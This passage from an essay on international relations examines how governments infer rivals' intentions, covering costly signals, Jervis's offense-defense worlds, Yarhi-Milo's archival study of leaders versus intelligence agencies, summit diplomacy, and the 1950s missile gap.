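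When initial trust was lowest, however, pairs of benign players fell into conflict between 60% and 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Heads of government may behave differently from students playing for a dollar, and governments have years in which to try again. But trust was also unusually easy to build in the laboratory, because the players knew the exact payoffs and the exact odds that their partner was hostile, which governments don't know.

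Prior beliefs can also affect how people interpret the signal itself. *Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports survey experiments with members of the American public about the nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to revise their beliefs after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed opinions further apart. Under Bayes' rule, a suspicious and a trusting observer who agree about how much a hostile state would lose by sending a signal should both become more trusting. Some suspicious respondents may have doubted that Iran was giving up much, in which case it would be reasonable for them to ignore the signal. Either way, a state that wants to reassure a rival has to convince the people in that rival state who are most inclined to dismiss its actions.

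### Jervis's four worlds

How much a state must give up to reassure its rivals depends partly on which weapons exist. Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma nearly disappears when the weapons that protect a state are different from those it needs to attack. A state that wants only to be safe can then buy forts and land mines, while an aggressor has to buy something else, and neighbors can see which kind a state has chosen. He combined this distinction with whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it, which gave him four possible worlds.

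| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | World 1: doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | World 2: the security dilemma exists, but two peaceful states can often both be safe. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | World 3: peaceful states can identify themselves, but aggression may succeed. | World 4: doubly stable. Peaceful states have no need of offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

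Jervis thinks the second world resembles most of history. The first resembles Europe before 1914, when leaders believed that attackers had a great advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. Yet he says the fourth world would have existed in those same years if leaders had understood their technology. Germany could have made itself safe by strengthening its defenses, even with strong enemies on both sides. Governments respond to what they believe about weapons, so a state that limits itself to defensive arms will reassure only neighbors who recognize them as defensive.

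Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent a lot of time trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Peaceful states sometimes want offensive weapons because defense would be too expensive without them, because they want to recover lost territory, or because they have promised to attack anyone who attacks an ally. Aggressors also want defensive weapons. In 1936 the German foreign minister explained that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not come to their aid. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover its advancing troops.

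The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied to the sceptics that even when a boundary is blurred, some territory is clearly on one side or the other. Most countries at the conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful for attack. Nuclear forces are a later example. A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation or the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so building more of them frightens a rival whatever the builder's reasons. Missiles on submarines are poor weapons against other submarines, so if both sides rely on them, one can build more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. It can also show restraint by not developing ways to hunt submarines.

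Civilian and military uses of AI overlap heavily, so AI models mostly belong in the top row of the table. This means a government can't do much to show that it is peaceful by building one sort of model rather than another.

### When a buildup is evidence of motive

The number of weapons a state buys may be informative even when the kinds of weapons reveal little. A state that wants only safety will buy arms until it feels safe. An expansionist state will buy at least as many, so nobody can tell the two apart until the buildup exceeds what safety requires. Neville Chamberlain reasoned this way in January 1939, when Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that German forces were already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why Germany wanted more arms.

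Chamberlain's suspicion was correct, but the same reasoning can go wrong. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States refused to let Japan have 70% as many heavy cruisers as the Americans and insisted on 60%. A Japanese spokesman said the difference would allow the United States to attack, and that the Japanese people would assume the Americans wanted to keep that option. The Japanese had judged the military effect well, since American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its own waters. But the effect was weak evidence of a plan to attack, because the United States could want a large fleet simply to guard two oceans.

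To use this test, an analyst has to estimate how much the rival needs in order to feel safe. That requires taking the rival's point of view, in which the analyst's own country is among the threats. Jervis warns that states are bad at this because they underestimate how menacing they look to others.

Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* builds these ideas into a general theory. According to the publisher's summary, a state's strategy depends on its own motives, the material conditions that determine what its forces can do, and what it knows about its adversary's motives. Power is only one factor in this theory. A weaker state can defend itself against a stronger one when great distances separate them or when it has capable nuclear forces, according to a George Washington University account of the theory (2012). Competition is therefore sensible under some conditions and a mistake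 under others, whereas Mearsheimer expects great powers to compete under nearly all conditions.

### The exchange of 2015/16

*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) is an exchange of letters in the journal *International Security* in which the two sides directly debate Rosato's article on the inscrutable intentions of great powers. Kydd and Glaser wrote a joint letter, the political scientists Mark Haas and John Owen also responded, and Rosato answered them.

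Glaser and Kydd disagree with Rosato mainly about the standard of proof. In Glaser's and Kydd's theories, evidence that lowers the probability of hostility from 0.5 to 0.3 may justify a different policy, even though it falls far short of the confidence Rosato asks for. Both sides could accept every number in the withdrawal example and still disagree about whether the government had learned enough to justify changing its policy.

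Haas and Owen are known for work on ideology, which an observer can see without waiting for a costly gesture. According to Steven Redd's (2007) review, the main thesis of Haas's book *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* is that leaders are more likely to see each other as threats the greater the ideological distance between them. Owen separates threats to a state's external security from threats to its leaders' hold on power at home, according to a review essay from H-Diplo, a scholarly network for diplomatic history. A government may fear a foreign rival partly because the rival's example encourages people at home who share the rival's ideology.

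These theories may well describe how leaders form their fears, but that doesn't settle Rosato's question. Leaders who trust governments that resemble their own could be reading real evidence or indulging a prejudice. To show that ideology is good evidence, Haas and Owen would need to establish that ideologically similar states have more compatible plans, not just that leaders believe they do. Owen's point about domestic fears gives some reason to think so, because a government has less cause to subvert a regime like its own.

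Rosato later expanded on his objections in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book. He divides the optimists' case into six arguments and rejects all of them. Four concern evidence about intentions, which can be firsthand or come secondhand from a state's declarations, interests or actions. The other two are that several weak clues can add up to a reliable one, and that a state's present intentions indicate its future ones. He concludes that it is "almost impossible" for great powers to trust each other.

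The argument about weak clues is better than this verdict suggests. A benign state makes the less informative withdrawal with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.6, so a single withdrawal lowers the probability of hostility from 0.5 to only 0.43. Five such steps would lower it to about 0.19 if a hostile state decided separately each time whether to pretend. Rosato has a point about that condition, because a hostile government that has adopted a policy of looking harmless will take all five steps for the same reason. If it would adopt such a policy with probability 0.6, and a benign state would take all five steps with probability 0.8, an observer learns no more from five steps than from one. Clues are therefore more informative when they come from different parts of a state, such as its budget, its military exercises and its treatment of weak neighbors, and when faking each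 one would require a separate sacrifice.

### How much confidence is enough?

The answer to this question depends on what a state would lose by trusting the wrong rival, so neither side can give a single number. In the one-round game above, a benign state lost 1 when a rival exploited it and needed a trust of at least 0.5. If it would lose 9, it needs 0.9, and if it would lose 99, it needs 0.99. Mearsheimer and Rosato usually have cases like the last one in mind, where a state that trusts the wrong rival loses its independence.

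Many states are secure enough to wait for clearer evidence of a rival's intentions. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government and could wait until an aggressor had made its plans clear. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself. The same evidence about a neighbor could sensibly have led Britain to trust it and Austria to refuse.

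People also disagree about how exposed their own country is. When American officials and scientists argued over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The two sides could have disagreed about the program even if they had agreed about Soviet intentions.

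Nuclear weapons have since reduced how much confidence great powers need in each other's intentions, because a country that can retaliate after any attack is very hard to conquer. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and are separated by an ocean, so by Glaser's reasoning each can tolerate considerable doubt about the other. Taiwan does not get the same protection from the ocean or the American arsenal, so doubts about China's intentions toward it are harder to tolerate.

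### Can anyone know a rival's future intentions?

Kydd's model assumes that a state remains benign or hostile from the first round to the second, but real governments change. Suppose that a reassuring step has lowered the probability of hostility to 0.2, and that a benign government has a 5% chance each year of turning hostile. Ignoring the chance that a hostile government becomes benign, the probability of hostility rises back above 0.5 within ten years. If the yearly chance is only 1%, it reaches just 0.28 in that time. Whether Rosato's pessimism about the future is justified therefore depends on how quickly great powers change their aims. Historians can investigate that rate, which surely differs between a stable government and one on the edge of revolution.

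A state can also make up for some of its ignorance about a rival's intentions by watching what the rival builds. Jervis points out that an aggressor has to build offensive weapons before it can use them. If that takes years and is hard to hide, a peaceful neighbor does not need to know what its rival will want in ten years, because it will have time to respond when the weapons begin to appear. This delay is another reason why physical restraint reassures better than a promise, since a new government could repudiate a promise immediately but would need years to rebuild a scrapped fleet.

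States have this warning time only while the dangerous capability is slow to build and easy to see. If a rival could acquire it quickly or in secret, its neighbors would have to rely on a forecast of its intentions, and costly actions are least useful for making such forecasts.

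## The finding that leaders and intelligence agencies use different evidence

Mearsheimer, Rosato, Glaser and Kydd argue mostly about what a government could sensibly conclude about a rival. Yarhi-Milo used archives to study what governments do conclude, and from what evidence. She examined more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, on three periods when American or British governments had to judge a dangerous adversary. In her 2013 article and her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she reports that leaders and their closest advisers judged an adversary's intentions mainly by its actions and by their personal impressions of its leaders, while intelligence agencies judged those intentions mainly by counting weapons.

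### Three theses and how to tell them apart

Yarhi-Milo compares three explanations of how officials judge an adversary's intentions. The capabilities thesis holds that they infer them from the size and growth of its forces. The behavior thesis holds that they rely on its costly actions other than arming, of which she examines three kinds: joining or leaving binding international institutions, sending troops into weaker states or withdrawing them, and signing arms control agreements.

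Her own explanation, the *selective attention thesis*, is that what officials notice depends on their beliefs and on where they work. Leaders focus on evidence that fits their own theories of the adversary and on vivid evidence, even if the adversary gave up nothing to provide it. Intelligence agencies focus on whatever they know most about, which is usually the adversary's armed forces.

| Thesis | What should change leaders' minds | What should change intelligence agencies' minds |
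|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Growth or cuts in the rival's forces | The same |
| Behavior | Costly actions, such as an invasion or a treaty | The same |
| Selective attention | Vivid information, and whatever each leader already considers revealing | Whatever the agency has most expertise in, usually the rival's forces |

An arms treaty offers a way to test these predictions. Suppose a rival signs a treaty in December and destroys its missiles over the next three years. An official who judges the rival by its behavior should become less worried in December, while one who judges it by its capabilities should become less worried only when it starts destroying the missiles. The two should also give different reasons for changing their minds.

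In each case, Yarhi-Milo checked when officials changed their view of the adversary and what evidence they cited. For the American agencies, she used National Intelligence Estimates, which are the intelligence community's coordinated written judgments. For Britain, she used the reports of the Chiefs of Staff, which combined the work of the three armed services' intelligence branches.

Officials don't always write down their real reasons, so it is important to check the dates as well as the reasons they give. An adviser may write a memo to persuade a president, and will then pick the evidence that seems most likely to do so.

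### Carter, Brzezinski and Vance, 1977–80

Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 with high hopes for détente, the relaxation of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. By his last year in office he had raised the defense budget and given up on getting the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty he had signed in June 1979 to limit nuclear forces.

The Soviet Union built up its forces throughout this period. American analysts thought that by 1980 or 1981 it would be able to destroy about four fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos. It signed SALT II, but it also intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, mostly at a low level or covertly. It used direct military force in two of them, Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

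Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was more suspicious of the Soviets from the start than Carter or Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state. In February 1978 he sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet weapons. Soviet and Cuban forces were then helping Ethiopia drive out a Somali army, and by March Brzezinski had concluded that Moscow was there as part of a larger design. Vance thought the Soviets were just taking opportunities as they arose, and called their actions in Africa "within the bounds of acceptable competition". Carter grew more distrustful but still considered the Soviets opportunistic.

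In the fall of 1979, reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused a panic in Washington. Brzezinski took the brigade as further evidence of Soviet expansion, but Carter and Vance were not persuaded. The panic subsided when officials realized the brigade had been there since 1962.

Carter changed his mind about Soviet goals after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He said in January that nothing else during his presidency had changed his opinion of them so dramatically. He also took the invasion personally. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna in June 1979, and had told Congress that they now had a better sense of each other "as leaders and as men". When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, Carter felt that his intelligence had been insulted. Vance called the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive,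 and he still thought Soviet aims were opportunistic long after he had left office.

None of the three men explained his view of Soviet intentions by pointing to the Soviet buildup. This is especially telling in Brzezinski's case, because citing the buildup would have helped him argue for a tougher policy. He did write to Carter in October 1977 that Soviet programs went beyond what deterrence required, but added that he did not know why.

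The intelligence agencies relied on the evidence Brzezinski left out. In a 1978 estimate, they predicted that the Soviets would keep behaving assertively as long as they saw their own strength growing and the West's declining. A year later Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, expected that over the next three to five years the Soviets would seek the greatest political advantage from their growing military superiority.

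The agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviets were opportunistic, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services' agencies thought they were expansionist. But they all based their judgments on Soviet strength, and the agencies that thought the Soviets were stronger also expected them to be more aggressive.

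### Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985–88

Ronald Reagan spent his first term saying the Soviet Union was bent on dominating the world, and he still thought it expansionist when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. His secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, was even more hawkish, while his secretary of state, George Shultz, was less so.

Gorbachev then did many things that a hostile leader would have been reluctant to do. In 1987 he accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required the Soviet Union to make deeper cuts than the United States. In February 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. At a Communist Party conference that year, he proposed competitive elections with secret ballots, term limits and an independent judiciary. If actions like these ever change how observers judge a leader's intentions, they should have done so in this case.

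Reagan and Shultz began to reconsider Soviet aims in 1987, largely because of the missile treaty, and by the middle of 1988 they believed those aims had changed. The withdrawal from Afghanistan impressed them because Moscow had claimed since 1968 the right to use force to keep communist governments in power, and it was now willing to let one fall. Reagan had asked Gorbachev to prove himself by withdrawing from Afghanistan, allowing greater religious freedom, releasing certain dissidents and being more open about Soviet security policy, but not by cutting Soviet forces. He liked to say that nations arm because they mistrust each other, rather than the other way around.

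Reagan also trusted his own impressions of Gorbachev, whom he met at four summits. Reagan called him a friend and said there was a chemistry between them. He was pleased when people whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev began to receive permits to leave the Soviet Union. Letting a few families go was a small concession for a superpower, but Reagan took it as a sign of good faith because Gorbachev was responding to him personally.

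Yarhi-Milo finds only moderate support for the behavior thesis in this case, partly because Reagan relied heavily on personal impressions. The dates suggest costly actions mattered more than she concludes. Reagan had already met Gorbachev in November 1985 and October 1986, but still said in 1986 that he had no illusions about ultimate Soviet intentions. He gave up that view only after the treaty and the withdrawal. The friendship may have made him readier to believe what he saw, but it did not change his mind by itself.

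Weinberger never changed his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal showed that the Soviet Union had given up its long-term aggressive designs. In 2002 he was still pointing out that Gorbachev was a committed communist. Weinberger had started out more hawkish than Shultz and had spent less time with the Soviet leaders, so it is unclear whether his beliefs or his limited contact with them did more to keep him suspicious.

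The intelligence agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz, and even then not completely. From 1985 to 1988 they wrote that Gorbachev wanted a pause in the competition so that he could rebuild the Soviet economy, and with it Soviet military power. They treated his arms proposals largely as propaganda. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, they issued an estimate that still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

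Some of this suspicion arose because the agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defense spending in the 1980s. They inferred intentions from forces, so they also overestimated Soviet hostility.

Their reports also bear on Mearsheimer's claim that the West relaxed because the Soviet Union had become weak. In 1988 American defense officials still thought that Soviet military power was growing. Gorbachev announced large cuts to his conventional forces in Eastern Europe that December, but the officials did not see a change in the military balance until late 1989, when the cuts were under way. Reagan had stopped regarding the Soviet Union as an evil empire more than a year earlier. The agencies noticed the country's economic decline, but they took it as the reason for a temporary truce and saw no change in Soviet aims.

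Shultz clashed repeatedly with Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, and later said he had little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union. In an interview about her book with Debenedetti (2016) in *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo gave these reports as an example of intelligence that a president essentially ignored.

### Chamberlain's government and Nazi Germany, 1934–39

British civilian leaders in the 1930s did not use the growth of German forces as their main evidence of Hitler's intentions. Their views hardened at very different times, usually in response to something Hitler had said or done. German rearmament should have been an ideal case for the capabilities thesis, because Germany was much weaker than Britain in 1934 and within a few years British officials thought it had overtaken them.

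| Observer | When the observer's view hardened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Vansittart, the most senior official at the Foreign Office | Mid-1934 | Hitler's writings, German speeches and broadcasts, and the militarization of German society |
| Anthony Eden, foreign secretary | March 1936 | German troops entered the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarized |
| Chiefs of Staff | Fall 1936 | Germany seemed to be arming for superiority, not just parity |
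| Lord Halifax, foreign secretary from 1938 | September 1938 | Hitler dictated terms over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia |
| Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937 | March 1939 | Germany occupied Czech lands that Hitler had promised to leave alone |

Vansittart reached his conclusion first, mostly from what Germans said and wrote, and he urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves". Speeches and books are usually weak evidence of intentions because leaders can easily mislead people in them. But Hitler had little to gain from sounding more aggressive than he was to the countries he hoped to keep passive, so his threats were better evidence than his promises.

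Chamberlain based his judgment on Hitler's promises and on meeting him in person. They met three times in September 1938, and after the first visit Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied on to keep his word. He told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler. Some ministers were sceptical because Hitler had broken promises before. Chamberlain also trusted the reports of Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin. On March 9, 1939, six days before German troops marched into Prague, Henderson wrote that Hitler was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman.

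Chamberlain took the invasion as a personal betrayal. He told his sister that he could not feel safe with Hitler, and told the Cabinet that it could no longer rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders. The invasion was a costly action, but so were several earlier ones that had left his opinion unchanged. This one also broke a promise Hitler had made to him in person, and it was the first time Hitler had seized territory where most people were not German. The second difference excuses Chamberlain's late change of mind better than vividness does, because Hitler's earlier actions had been consistent with Chamberlain's belief that Hitler planned to unite all Germans in one state.

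Henderson had at least named a test in advance. He wrote in July 1937 that he would doubt Germany's aggressive intentions toward Britain until Germany went back on the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the size of the German fleet. Hitler renounced that agreement in April 1939. The test was clear, but it was of little use as a warning because Germany had already taken Austria and Czechoslovakia by then.

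The British Chiefs of Staff were calculating when Germany would be ready for war. Late in 1937 they thought the German generals were unlikely to consider their army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939 or 1940. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942. In November 1938 the British military attaché in Berlin said that war was likely in the autumn of 1939, because the German army would then be at its most efficient.

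These forecasts are weaker evidence for the selective attention thesis than the American estimates. In Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff may have counted divisions only because that was their job. Yarhi-Milo accepts that this rules out firm conclusions about how they judged Hitler's long-term aims. Many of the forecasts also concern when Germany could fight and contain little about whether it wanted to.

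British leaders did sometimes infer intentions from capabilities. When Chamberlain asked Mussolini in January 1939 why Germany still wanted more arms, he was treating the buildup as a sign of aggressive plans. But he trusted Hitler's assurances for another two months, so the buildup can't have been the evidence he relied on most.

Not all the ministers ignored intelligence. In the winter of 1938–39, reports that Hitler was seriously considering an attack in the West led most of the Cabinet to doubt that his aims were limited. Halifax said the reports were impossible to ignore. They were about Hitler's plans rather than the number of aircraft he had. Leaders may therefore be more willing to listen to intelligence agencies than the American cases suggest, if the agencies have evidence about plans.

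### Why leaders trust what they have seen and what they already believe

In her published summary, Yarhi-Milo reports strong support for the selective attention thesis and mixed support for the other two. She explains the leaders' behavior with psychological findings that people remember information better, and give it more weight, when it is concrete, close to them and emotionally involving. A president who has spent hours talking with a rival in person is likely to remember the rival's face and voice better than missile counts, and to give those impressions more weight, even if the counts are more reliable. Leaders in all three cases paid attention to their counterparts' tone, mannerisms and mood.

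Leaders also have their own theories about what reveals an adversary's intentions. A leader who believes that governments start wars to distract their people from trouble at home will see riots in a rival's cities as a warning, while a colleague who doesn't believe this may consider the riots irrelevant to foreign policy.

Leaders' earlier opinions of the adversary also matter. Hawks tend to dismiss a reassuring action as a trick or an economic necessity, while doves are more inclined to accept it. This fits Brzezinski and Vansittart, who were quick to see expansion, and Weinberger, who was never reassured.

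Rational people can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different beliefs. Suppose that just before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter thought there was a 40% chance that it was expansionist and Vance thought there was a 10% chance. Suppose they also agreed that an expansionist state was three times as likely to invade as an opportunistic one. By Bayes' rule, the invasion should raise Carter's estimate to 67% and Vance's to 25%. Carter would then call the Soviet Union expansionist, and Vance would still call it opportunistic.

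Yarhi-Milo recognizes that starting beliefs matter in both accounts. She claims that some leaders do not update at all after a costly action, and that others update after a costless one. Reagan's and Chamberlain's reliance on private assurances is good evidence that costless gestures influence leaders. It is harder to show that a leader learned nothing from a costly action, because the records usually show which of three broad categories he put the adversary in, but not how sure he was. The clearest example of a leader not updating is Weinberger, who rejected one concession after another and said they had no bearing on Soviet aims.

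### Why agencies count

Intelligence agencies put most of their effort into tracking an adversary's forces because forces are relatively easy to track. Large units live in garrisons that satellites can photograph, and they have to train from time to time. When a president asks what the adversary intends, an agency relies on the knowledge of those forces it has built up over decades, because it has no equally good way to find out what the adversary's leaders are thinking. George Tenet, a former director of central intelligence, admitted that agencies find it far easier to count an adversary's heads than to work out "what is going on inside them".

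This explanation and the capabilities thesis make the same prediction about agencies, so the intelligence reports alone can't show which is correct. The comparison with leaders can, because if capabilities were simply the best evidence available, presidents should have used them too.

One reason for caution is that governments commission many of these reports to find out about weapons. Several of the estimates Yarhi-Milo cites belong to a yearly series on Soviet strategic nuclear forces, so we would expect them to discuss those forces. She reduces this problem by looking only at the passages on intentions, and the agencies argued the same way in their 1978 estimate of Soviet goals worldwide. But analysts who had spent months on a report about missiles may have mentioned missiles first without believing that only missiles mattered.

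The agencies' reasoning was also partly circular. To project how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in ten years, analysts had to assume something about what it wanted, and they then used the projection as evidence of what it wanted. An analyst who assumed that the Soviets sought superiority would project a large force, which would then seem to confirm the assumption.

Analysts knew that their judgments about intentions were weak. Gates called the subject the "biggest single trap". Turner said that whenever he briefed Carter after a summit, he had to consider that Carter might understand Brezhnev better, because Carter had met him and Turner had not. Brzezinski complained that the agencies gave the president little help in working out what the Soviets were trying to do.

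A state that wants to reassure a rival may therefore need to convince both the rival's leaders and its intelligence analysts, who look at different evidence. A warm summit may persuade the rival's president but not its analysts, while cuts to the state's own forces may do the opposite. Yarhi-Milo also concludes that a state need not fear that foreign leaders will automatically assume the worst from the size of its forces. The leaders in her cases did not, which counts against offensive realism as a description of how governments behave. Mearsheimer could still argue that they should have, citing Chamberlain as an example.

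### Can a meeting reveal intentions?

Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue in *The Personal Touch* that leaders treat their personal impressions of each other as credible evidence of sincerity, alongside the costly signals that scholars usually study. This is a claim about what leaders believe, and they could be mistaken. If leaders will rely on these impressions anyway, it matters whether the impressions are accurate.

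The political scientist Marcus Holmes argues that meeting in person helps people understand each other's intentions. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, bases this argument on mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do the same thing. If the brain can pick up other people's intentions directly, a meeting could convey more than either side chooses to say. Holmes (2018) extended the argument into a book that draws more widely on neuroscience and psychology. He objects to the common assumption among scholars that nobody can discern another person's intentions.

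The neuroscience is disputed. The philosophical paper *Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition* concludes that mirror neurons have only a "fairly minimal role" in how people understand each other. Even if Holmes is right about the brain, seeing that someone is about to pick up a cup is very different from knowing whether a government will invade its neighbor in five years. The listener has to detect a plan, perhaps a secret one, that the speaker has had weeks to prepare to hide.

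*Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*, a William & Mary article on Holmes's work, describes other objections from sceptics: leaders lie and change their minds, and regimes and national priorities change. A meeting might expose a lie, but it can't reveal what the next leader will want. The evidence for the value of meetings also tends to come from people who attended them, and diplomats who believe they can read people have an obvious interest in saying so. In a review of Holmes's book, de Posch (2018) notes that scholars have neglected diplomacy partly because most of the sources are insiders' reflections, which are hard to generalize from.

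In *Trusting Enemies*, Nicholas Wheeler goes further than Holmes. He argues that two leaders can form a bond in which each cares about the other's security and stops calculating the risk of betrayal, and he says this bond lets them read each other's peaceful signals correctly. Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) discuss the book with him in *Roundtable XI-4*. Only one of the book's three cases, the Soviet-American one, produced both such a bond and an agreement. In another, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, came to trust each other at a meeting in Lahore, but Pakistan's military leaders sabotaged the result. Even if Sharif was sincere and Vajpayee judged him correctly, India would have been wrong to relax, because Sharif did not control what Pakistan did.

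Janice Gross Stein, one of the reviewers, offers an example of trust without friendship. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Jerusalem in 1977 and publicly recognized Israel. He and Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, disliked each other intensely, but Stein says most of Israel's senior leaders read Sadat's intentions correctly after the visit. Wheeler replies that Begin did not. Either way, the peace treaty that followed has lasted for decades. Sadat had publicly taken an enormous political risk, which gave the Israelis better evidence of his intentions than his manner did.

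The summits between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un had the opposite result. The two men praised each other after meeting in Singapore in 2018, and Trump said he trusted Kim. Their next meeting, in Hanoi, ended without an agreement, and North Korea tested a short-range missile a few months later. Wheeler and Holmes have raised the possibility of "fake bonding", in which one leader pretends to like the other to win concessions. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on rapport, because warmth is evidence of good intentions only if hostile leaders are worse at showing it than friendly ones, and politicians often reach high office because they are good at being liked.

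Yarhi-Milo, who also reviewed the book, points out that Wheeler's theory can't predict which meetings will produce trust. An observer therefore can't know in advance whether a leader's meeting will turn out like Reagan's with Gorbachev at Reykjavik or Chamberlain's with Hitler at Munich. Reagan and Chamberlain used much the same method to judge their counterparts, and both were confident in it. Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti that this method is highly biased, and mentioned George W. Bush, who said after meeting Vladimir Putin that he had looked him in the eye and seen his soul.

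### How far the finding reaches

All the observers in Yarhi-Milo's cases worked for Western democracies, and all the adversaries were dictatorships. She chose democracies as the observers because they open their archives, which dictatorships mostly do not. Leaders and agencies may be less independent of each other in a dictatorship, where analysts have more to fear from contradicting the leader. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 10-15*, on Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott's study of intelligence failures, offers some support for this. In that study, the authoritarian manner of Joseph Stalin and of the American general Douglas MacArthur led them and their staffs to reinforce each other's misplaced confidence. MacArthur's example suggests that a domineering leader can have this effect in a democracy too.

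Later experiments have tested parts of the thesis. The survey experiments on the Iran nuclear agreement, described earlier, support the idea that people read a costly signal through their existing beliefs, but the participants were ordinary Americans. In an experiment published in 2018, Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon asked current and former members of Israel's parliament how likely a foreign leader was to stand firm in a crisis. Public threats and military mobilization both made the leader seem more resolved, as the theory of costly signals predicts. How credible the politicians found these signals varied with their general views on foreign policy, not with their military or political experience.

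This result supports costly signals more than the archives do, since real politicians noticed the signals and responded in the expected direction. But the experimenters described each signal in a sentence or two, with nothing to distract from it, whereas Carter had to pick out the important signals from hundreds of reports while also dealing with inflation and a hostage crisis. Such experiments can show how leaders interpret a signal once they notice it, but they are a poor test of which signals leaders notice. Resolve in a crisis also differs from a state's long-term aims. Neither experiment compared politicians with intelligence analysts, so the evidence for a split between them still comes mainly from the archives.

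The analysts in those archives nearly always had something to count. They made mistakes about Soviet missiles and German aircraft, but they could watch factories, airfields and silos, and correct their figures as new evidence came in. Yarhi-Milo expects agencies to use whatever they know best, which has usually been weapons because weapons are hard to hide. We can't learn from her cases what analysts do when an adversary has hidden its weapons.

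## What analysts did in five cases of hidden weapons or hidden plans

Analysts may estimate an adversary's hidden weapons from what they think it wants, or infer its hidden plans from its weapons. Declassified estimates and official inquiries let us follow this reasoning in five cases: the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the Team B dispute of 1976, the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, the Soviet biological weapons program, and the American estimate of Iraqi weapons in 2002.

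These cases are famous because analysts made serious mistakes or disagreed bitterly, so they can't show how often analysts are wrong. Governments seldom hold an inquiry into an estimate that turned out to be correct. The selection also leaves out secrets nobody has discovered and nearly everything analysts in Moscow and Beijing wrote about the West.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts could follow the missile tests with radar and intercepted signals, and U-2 spy planes had photographed the test range. But the planes had not photographed most of the places where the Soviets might be deploying missiles.

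Late that year the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash program. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the affair, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces this number to an earlier mistake. In the mid-1950s Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 long-range bombers. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, and the Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed.

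CIA economists then studied the numbers on the bombers' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten, so the Soviets had about half as many as the Air Force thought. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast but kept their belief about Soviet aims. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

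That belief predated any evidence about missiles. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that by mid-1946 American officials fully agreed that Soviet leaders expected a historically destined conflict with the West.

By early 1960 the agencies had lowered their estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed, and by how much. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, answered that the new figures also drew on better evidence about the Soviet program.

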